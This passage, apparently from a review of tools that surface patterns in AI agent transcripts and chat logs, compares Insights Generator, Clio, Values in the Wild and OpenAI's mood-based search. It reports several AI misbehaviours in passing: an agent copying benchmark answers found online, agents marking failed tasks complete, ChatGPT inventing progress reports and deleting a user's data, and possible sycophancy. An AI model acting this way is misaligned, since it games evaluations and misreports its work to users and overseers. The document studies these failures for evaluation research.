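Another way to test a finding is to see whether people can use it to improve an agent. *Insights Generator* tested this with professional software engineers, who received a report on an agent's failures and tried to improve the agent's *scaffold*, the prompts and code that turn a model into an agent. In the main study, 12 engineers had 90 minutes each to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six from a rival system based on Claude Code. The engineers did not know which system had written their report.

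| | Spreadsheet tasks solved | Professional tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified scaffold | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| After the rival's report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| After an Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

Performance on the spreadsheet tasks improved by 30.4 percentage points over the unmodified scaffold. No group of engineers worked without a report, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the report and how much from 90 minutes of expert work. All 12 engineers were experienced, had a coding assistant and could read 250 transcripts, so they would probably have improved the scaffold without the report.

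The comparison between the two reports is sounder. Engineers with the Insights Generator report did 14.2 points better than those with the rival's report (p = 0.016), which suggests that it was more useful. But everyone in a group read the same report, so the result may not hold for other reports from the same systems.

The baseline is also uncertain. The results table lists GPT-5.2 as the spreadsheet agent's model, but according to the study protocol, the modified scaffolds ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The protocol gives the engineers a reference pass rate of 44% for the unmodified scaffold on a separate set of 50 tasks. If the true baseline was closer to 44% than to 27%, the gain would be nearer 13 points.

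The second study used APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with eight engineers in each group. Scores after an Insights Generator report were only about one point above the baseline, and the difference between the reports was not quite significant (p = 0.053). The gain on spreadsheets may therefore depend on faults that were easy to fix.

A separate experiment, which used a coding agent instead of engineers, did include a condition without reports. The agent modified the scaffold over several rounds. The table gives the score on held-out tasks for the round that did best on a validation set.

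| What the coding agent received | Spreadsheets, trial 1 | Spreadsheets, trial 2 | Professional tasks solved, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold only | 80% | 75.8% | 35 |
| Scaffold and raw transcripts | not run | 82.8% | 39 |
| Insights Generator report | 80% | 87.9% | 28 |
| Rival's report | 76% | 81.8% | 23 |

The unmodified scaffold solved 41% to 44% of the spreadsheet tasks and about 31 of the 144 professional tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, the coding agent achieved about 85% as much improvement without a report or transcripts as it did with Insights Generator, averaged over the two trials. On the professional tasks, it did better with raw transcripts than with any report.

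*Insights Generator* emphasises a higher figure for the professional tasks, 42 of 144, which comes from choosing the best round by its test score. This favours conditions with more rounds, and Insights Generator had seven, compared with two for raw transcripts and three for the scaffold alone. The figures in the table are also unreliable, because validation scores predicted test scores only weakly on this benchmark.

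The reports may still have prevented some bad changes. In the first spreadsheet trial, the coding agent without a report did well in its first round and then added an instruction to guess a value instead of leaving a cell blank. Some correct answers were blank cells, and the score fell from 80% to 58%. The mistake would have been easy to notice in new transcripts.

One finding from the same experiment suggests why a report might add little. Insights Generator attributed 84% of first-round failures to formulas that the agent had saved as plain text. If that figure is right, anyone who read three failed runs at random would have a 99.6% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Finding such a common fault is useful, but it doesn't test whether people need help to discover behaviour.

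Scale AI's post about *Insights Generator* describes an agent on a question-answering benchmark that found the benchmark's data online and took the answer from it. The agent did this too rarely to noticeably affect the average score. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, 50 of 51 failed runs were marked as complete by the agent. In most of them, the agent had checked only whether a command succeeded, not whether it had done what the user wanted.

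Insights Generator also includes a check of the tool's evidence. All 951 transcripts cited in its reports on the spreadsheet tasks and a set of academic questions existed, but only 62% of the quotes on the spreadsheet tasks and 41% on the academic questions matched the transcripts word for word. The others may be paraphrases, but the check couldn't confirm this.

In another check, a language model compared findings with up to three of the transcripts they cited. It rated about 82% of the findings across all the systems tested as fully supported. The researchers then removed the unsupported findings from some Insights Generator reports and had LLM judges compare the two versions. The judges chose the version with the unsupported findings in 13 of 16 comparisons. LLM judges can evidently favor a long list of findings even when some lack support, so a high rating from one is poor evidence that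 the findings are meaningful.

### Patterns across conversations: Clio

Users of a chat service aren't limited to the tasks chosen for a benchmark. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them.

Clio has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leave out private details. It then clusters the answers and names each cluster, much as the Gemini project did. It also summarises each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy and on a map. Analysts can start with a broad category such as writing and move to narrower ones, or colour the map by features such as language or how often Claude refused.

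In a million conversations, Clio found thousands of clusters, including dream interpretation and requests for Claude to run tabletop role-playing games. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, which Anthropic then banned. The abuse was visible only as a pattern across many conversations, because a single request for promotional text looks ordinary. Somebody reading transcripts one at a time would probably have missed it, so this is one of the better examples of a tool finding something that human readers would not.

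To validate Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that it can sort conversations in several languages into broad subjects. The test did not measure whether Clio can find a strange behaviour that occurs in only a few conversations, or whether it can identify patterns in Claude's behaviour as well as in users' requests.

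Clio's privacy rules make rare behaviours harder to find. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. These rules protect users well, but they would also hide a failure that affected only three people. Analysts see only summaries, so they can't check a cluster by reading its conversations. Cost is a much smaller obstacle, since analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

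### Values in Claude's replies

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used the same framework to study Claude's own behaviour. They defined a value as a consideration about what is good or important that appears to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the coding model might record "personal agency". The definition covers only patterns in the replies, not what Claude is like inside.

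Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. A model removed those in which Claude mainly gave facts, which left 308,210. Human reviewers found that this filter was right 94% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then extracted the values from each conversation and gave them short labels. This produced 3,307 different values, which they clustered and grouped under five headings: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

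Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but this figure doesn't account for values the model missed. The most common values were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). A reviewer would probably accept a label as general as "helpfulness" for almost any useful reply, yet the model recorded it in fewer than a quarter of conversations. The percentages therefore depend partly on which of the applicable values the model recorded.

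Comparing contexts gave more informative results. Huang and colleagues calculated how much more often a value appeared in a type of task than chance would predict, using the adjusted Pearson residual:

r = (O − E) / √[E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)]

Here O is the observed number of cases with both the value and the task, and E is the number expected if they were unrelated. The other two terms are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose 300 of 10,000 cases involve "healthy boundaries" and 200 involve relationship advice. By chance, six would involve both. If 60 do, the residual is (60 − 6) / √(6 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 22.6. Huang and colleagues treated residuals above 4.33 as significant, a threshold that allows for the many pairs they tested.

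In real conversations with Claude, "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content. These patterns are meaningful, but mostly what Anthropic would have hoped for and expected.

A few conversations were labelled with rare values such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Most of these labels appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 31 each. Huang and colleagues recognised these conversations as possible *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards, and passed them to Anthropic's safety teams. An average would have hidden these cases, and someone reading a thousand random conversations would probably have seen none with a given label.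 The paper doesn't report how many were real jailbreaks, or whether Anthropic's existing monitoring had already caught them.

Other patterns are hard to interpret even when the labels are accurate. When Claude supported users who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. They also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpful behaviour in its own conversations. Having another company's model label the conversations would be a useful check.

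### Users' reactions as a clue

OpenAI has searched ChatGPT conversations more directly for bad behaviour. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), language models looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused the change. The models quoted their evidence, and clustering revealed common problems. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

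In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and invented progress reports, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer to continue. Each offer was harmless on its own, but together they annoyed the user. In a third, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the fault became clear only when the user reported losing all their data.

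Sheahan checked the method's results for different models against what people already knew about them. The method found, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. In a separate test against labels from human experts, more capable judges identified problems more accurately, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1. These results make it likely that the method responds to real differences, but rediscovering known differences doesn't show how many unknown ones it would find.

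A search that starts with unhappy users can also miss problems that may leave users satisfied, such as unjustified praise or a convincing false answer. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes noticed problems that users apparently hadn't, but the analysis included only conversations that showed the user's mood worsening. Researchers could estimate what this filter misses by applying the same judges to a random sample of conversations without that change.

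### Failed searches and missed behaviours

Researchers are more likely to write about a search if it finds something. Suppose 40 teams each examine a benchmark and two of them find a flaw. If only those two publish, readers see two successes and none of the 38 failures. Nobody knows the success rate of Hodoscope, Docent or similar tools, because there is no record of the searches that found nothing.

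Published reports of successes also leave out most of the wasted effort. Zhong and colleagues note that many distinctive clusters reflect legitimate differences in strategy, but they don't report how many harmless clusters a reviewer has to inspect for each real problem. The tool saves a lot of work if that number is three, but if it is 300, reading outputs at random might be just as good for some behaviours.

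The number of missed behaviours is even harder to estimate. OpenHands removed one shortcut from Commit0, but the repaired scores could still depend on another that nobody has noticed. Comparing several tools gives some idea of how much a single tool misses. *Insights Generator* pooled the findings of all its systems on the spreadsheet tasks and obtained 50 groups of observations. The tool itself had contributed findings to only 12 of them. Some of the other 38 may be trivial or wrong, but one tool's report clearly contains only part of what other tools would propose.

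A method ecologists use to count animals they can't all see could give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 10 real faults and an independent search finds 8, with 4 in common. The second search found 40% of the first search's faults. If it also found 40% of all faults, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two searches together found 14, so about six remain. This estimate would probably be too low, because both searches tend to find the obvious faults, and two tools built on similar models may miss the same ones.

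Outsiders can check some of these cases more easily than others. OpenHands publishes complete transcripts of its benchmark runs, so anyone can look for the copied solutions in Commit0 or run a different tool on the same data. Anthropic released its list of values and their frequencies, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could reasonably publish the private conversations behind their findings, so readers have to trust the companies' choice of examples.

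Neubig says that tools like Hodoscope will become part of OpenHands' regular benchmark analysis. OpenHands could then collect the missing figures by recording every search, how long it took and which clusters proved harmless. If another reviewer also spent the same amount of time reading without the tool, developers could see how often the tool finds something that ordinary reading misses.

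## What analysts and developers report

Few developers record how often a tool finds something that ordinary reading misses, so most evidence from daily practice comes from asking people who code text or build products with language models.

### Qualitative researchers

For *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 qualitative researchers from seven fields in the summer of 2024. Sixteen were PhD students, and most worked at North American universities. Fourteen were already trying out language models for collecting or analysing data, mainly through ChatGPT's website.

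Some researchers valued the model's help in naming what they had already noticed. One had interviewed people about grief and saw clear groups in their answers, but could not find names that were inclusive enough. Without seeing the interviews, ChatGPT suggested themes from existing theories, and these guided the final codebook. Another researcher gave ChatGPT passages they had already interpreted, to see whether its interpretation matched theirs. Both already had an interpretation, so the model helped more with wording and checking than with discovery.

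The codes ChatGPT made from scratch disappointed several researchers. One called them "very high level and abstract", and another found them "uninteresting in a way". Newer models would probably do better, and ChatGPT's website was not designed for qualitative coding.

An anthropologist worried about themes that a model had already worked out: "how do I know that I haven't missed something that is potentially interesting?" Others feared losing what they learn by handling the material themselves. One said that the connections between their themes were better because they had spent time coding the material. Some pointed out that a model misses an interviewee's hesitations and gestures. This matters less for model outputs, which are usually only text.

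*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* reports on a September 2025 workshop that raised the point about familiarity more sharply. At the workshop, 25 software-engineering researchers split into five groups and spent half an hour listing the opportunities and risks of using language models at each stage of thematic analysis. They mostly debated where the models belong in the process, unlike those who reject generative AI in reflexive research altogether.

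They expected models to save effort, process more text than people can, and "identify alternative taxonomies or codes". New categories could well lead to discoveries. For example, a codebook arranged by what the user did would show that most errors follow a user's correction, a pattern that a codebook arranged by type of error may hide.

Two groups warned that analysts who skip manual open coding lose the chance to get to know the data. The organisers' workflow already had people read the material before the model coded it, so these groups seem to have thought that reading alone is not enough, perhaps because coding forces an analyst to decide what each passage shows. One group proposed that people do the coding and a model then suggests themes. Participants also noted that a model can produce so many codes that checking them takes up much of the time saved. These are experienced researchers'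 opinions of a proposed workflow that they did not try during the session.

### People who read model outputs

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed eight people who study language models or build products with them, including two doctors and three start-up founders or chief technology officers. All eight read outputs themselves. One founder printed a thousand outputs and marked the ones that worked. Another had a few people sit in a conference room and read through a large number of outputs.

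All eight said automatic evaluations were not useful for developing their applications. Several had checked whether benchmark scores predicted which model would suit them best, and found no relationship. Gero and colleagues concluded that automated analysis "rarely captured" what the interviewees were looking for. The complaints were mainly about scores, so they count less against suggested codes, which can at least point to a passage. But the interviewees also seemed to prefer working directly with the text, without first having to say what they were looking for. A tool that opens with a list of codes makes that harder.

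Gero and colleagues built an interface that shows every output in full and highlights similarities and differences. For example, it can give the same colour to similar sentences that appear at similar points in different outputs. They asked 24 graduate students to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. The students listed more differences with the highlights than with a plain list (p < 0.01), though they spent about a minute longer on the task. The researchers did not count how many of the listed differences were real.

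The tool highlights what is common across outputs, so one student looked for sentences without any colour, reasoning that such a sentence was "probably a unique thing". This is a promising way to look for rare behaviour. In a separate case study, a participant who had been reluctant to view many outputs at once put 50 on the screen and noticed that her prompt had failed in one of them. However, the interface is meant for tens or hundreds of outputs, not 100,000.

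### Criteria drift

People may work out what they are looking for only as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine developers tried EvalGen, a tool that uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria for judging outputs, based on the prompt that produced them. The developers worked with outputs in which a model picked out and described up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. They edited the suggested criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used the grades to choose an automatic test for each criterion.

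The developers kept changing their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two developers first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to reconsider whether names taken from hashtags were acceptable. This developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

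Criteria drift matters for suggested codes because an analyst can settle on a suggested definition before working out what should count. Suppose a tool suggests the code "claims a check it did not make", and an agent that ran no tests writes "The fix should work now." After reading 20 transcripts, an analyst might decide that the code applies because users take this as a claim of testing, or that it doesn't because "should" is an honest hedge. An analyst who accepts the code at the first transcript may never consider the question, and the coding model will then determine whether such sentences count in every later transcript.

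An analyst who changes a definition also has to go back to the transcripts already coded, as in constant comparison, and this is easy to neglect. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels kept consistent this way would produce a good kappa but would no longer match what the grader thinks.

EvalGen's suggestions came from the prompt, so they could not reflect surprises in the outputs. A tool that reads transcripts should point out some of these surprises, but people would still have to decide which ones are faults. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to legal standards that judges refine case by case. The developers used EvalGen for 40 minutes at most, so the study can't show whether their criteria would eventually have stopped changing.

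Eight of the nine developers were also pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said, "I get writer's block when thinking about what assertions to write." Two developers graded outputs before asking for suggestions, and one of them found rules that were not in the prompt. A developer who had started with the suggestions said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The nine were less positive when asked whether the finished tests matched their grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4.

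Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen's tests, based on criteria the researchers chose, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for the automatic system's tests. Both sets of tests wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well. The researchers had graded all the outputs, so their knowledge of the common faults may explain some of EvalGen's advantage on the product descriptions.

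### Reading before seeing suggestions

Shreya Shankar, who led the EvalGen study, and Hamel Husain have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products. They recommend a form of inductive coding that they call error analysis. According to Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, which they updated in September 2026, it works as follows:

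1. The team collects representative transcripts, and an agent clusters them to choose a varied sample.
2. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 transcripts before seeing any suggestions, and writes a note on each problem. Beginners note only the first failure in a transcript, because it often causes the later ones.
3. The analyst groups the notes into categories, possibly with a model's help, and counts the failures in each.
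4. The agent searches the remaining transcripts for likely examples of these failures, and the analyst accepts or rejects each one.
5. The analyst stops when new transcripts no longer reveal failures or change the categories. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of about 100 varied transcripts.

Their earlier advice was stricter. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), on Hamel's Blog, tells readers never to delegate the initial open coding, and to use a model for grouping only after coding 30 to 50 transcripts. The post warns that a model might file repeated complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", and the team would then miss how often users mention slow replies. A model might also group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different fixes.

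Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, recalls the same kind of mistake in class, when ChatGPT turned notes on failures into categories but left out "Did not invoke tool". The course therefore has students apply the model's categories to the notes by hand. If a note fits none of them, students can see that a category is missing, which they might not notice from a quick look at the list.

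Thirty random transcripts will usually include a failure that occurs in 10% of the collection, but not one that occurs in 1%. The agent's search in step 4 helps little, because it looks for failures that the analyst has already described. A varied sample may catch rare failures more often than a random one if the clustering separates unusual transcripts from the rest.

Shankar has since developed a tool that is better suited to criteria drift than a fixed list of categories. According to *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026), the tool updates the categories while a person annotates, checks earlier transcripts for each new pattern, and uses the annotations to choose what the person reads next.

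Husain and Shankar (2026) say in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* that they have seen the same avoidable mistakes while helping more than 50 companies. They complain that many tools push people towards full automation before they have looked at their data. Their experience is extensive, but it is not a controlled comparison, and they sell a course on the method they recommend.

### When nobody can read enough

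The case for early suggestions is strongest for very large collections. Reading 100,000 transcripts at one minute each would take about ten months of full-time work. A small sample will miss most rare behaviours, however carefully the analyst reads it, but a tool that reads everything might find some of them.

In September 2026, Husain, who usually argues for reading conversations first, reviewed in *Hamel's Blog* an Anthropic tool that proposes likely failures and builds tests for them. Without that reading, the tool found problems in an apartment-leasing assistant's conversations, including in how the assistant handed callers over to people. Husain called this the best performance they had seen from a tool that looks for problems in a single pass. Husain didn't mind the tool suggesting failures, but objected to its prompting users to choose one to test before they had read any conversations.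 It recommended the rules for transferring calls, and Husain could not tell whether this was a real problem or worth the effort.

Suggestions can also get worse as a collection grows. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports on a model that read survey answers one after another and maintained its own codebook. The codes were useful at first but became too broad or redundant as it read more answers, and the model rarely corrected them.

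Analysts can usually both read transcripts themselves and use a tool's suggestions. One sociologist interviewed by Schroeder and colleagues was looking for gender-based harassment in millions of Reddit comments. The sociologist developed 16 to 18 categories from initial data, had a model label the comments, and then analysed the results by hand. Reading 30 transcripts at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which is well worth spending to avoid acting on a bad codebook. Even if the sample contains nothing rare, the analyst learns what is normal for the model and can better judge a suggestion that some behaviour is strange. The main exception is material that nobody is allowed to read. Anthropic's analysts see only Clio's summaries of private conversations, so they have to start from the tool's suggestions.

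### Influences that analysts notice

Reading the data before using a model does not completely protect an analyst from the model's influence. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, one researcher read all 1,500 survey answers and open-coded 400 of them before using a model. The team then adapted an existing list of values, adding codes for wanting AI to seem human and for wanting a relationship with it. The first became one of the study's most divisive categories, with 131 people in favour and 76 against. The team would have missed it with the original list.

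The same researcher saw the model's labels before coding the full set, and later reported that this had made them more sensitive to the category "Obedient". Seeing the labels may have improved their coding by helping them notice real requests for obedience that they would have overlooked, or made it worse by leading them to see such requests where there were none. A second person coded a tenth of the answers without seeing the model's labels, but the category appeared in only 85 of the 1,500 answers, so that sample would contain about eight or nine cases, too few to show whether the coding got better or worse.

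The researcher was not aware of any other systematic influence, but people can report only the influences they notice. In the experiment with 410 crowdworkers, suggestions made people more confident in their understanding but did not measurably improve it. An analyst's statement that suggestions had no effect is therefore weak evidence. Similarly, the interviewee who feared missing a theme could not have known whether they had.

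Self-reports are much better evidence of how people work and why they give up on a tool. An experiment that measured only speed and agreement would not have shown that a founder prints out a thousand outputs, or that developers change their criteria halfway through grading. But the interviewees may be unusually interested in these tools. Shankar and colleagues recruited their nine developers through a Twitter post about the problem that EvalGen addresses, and Schroeder and colleagues found some of their interviewees through personal contacts.

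Analysts can make their reports easier to check by saving their codes before they open the model's suggestions. If the survey researcher had coded 400 answers for "Obedient", seen the model's labels and then coded the same answers again, anyone could have counted the changes. A person who had not seen the model's labels could then have read each answer whose code had changed and judged which code was right.
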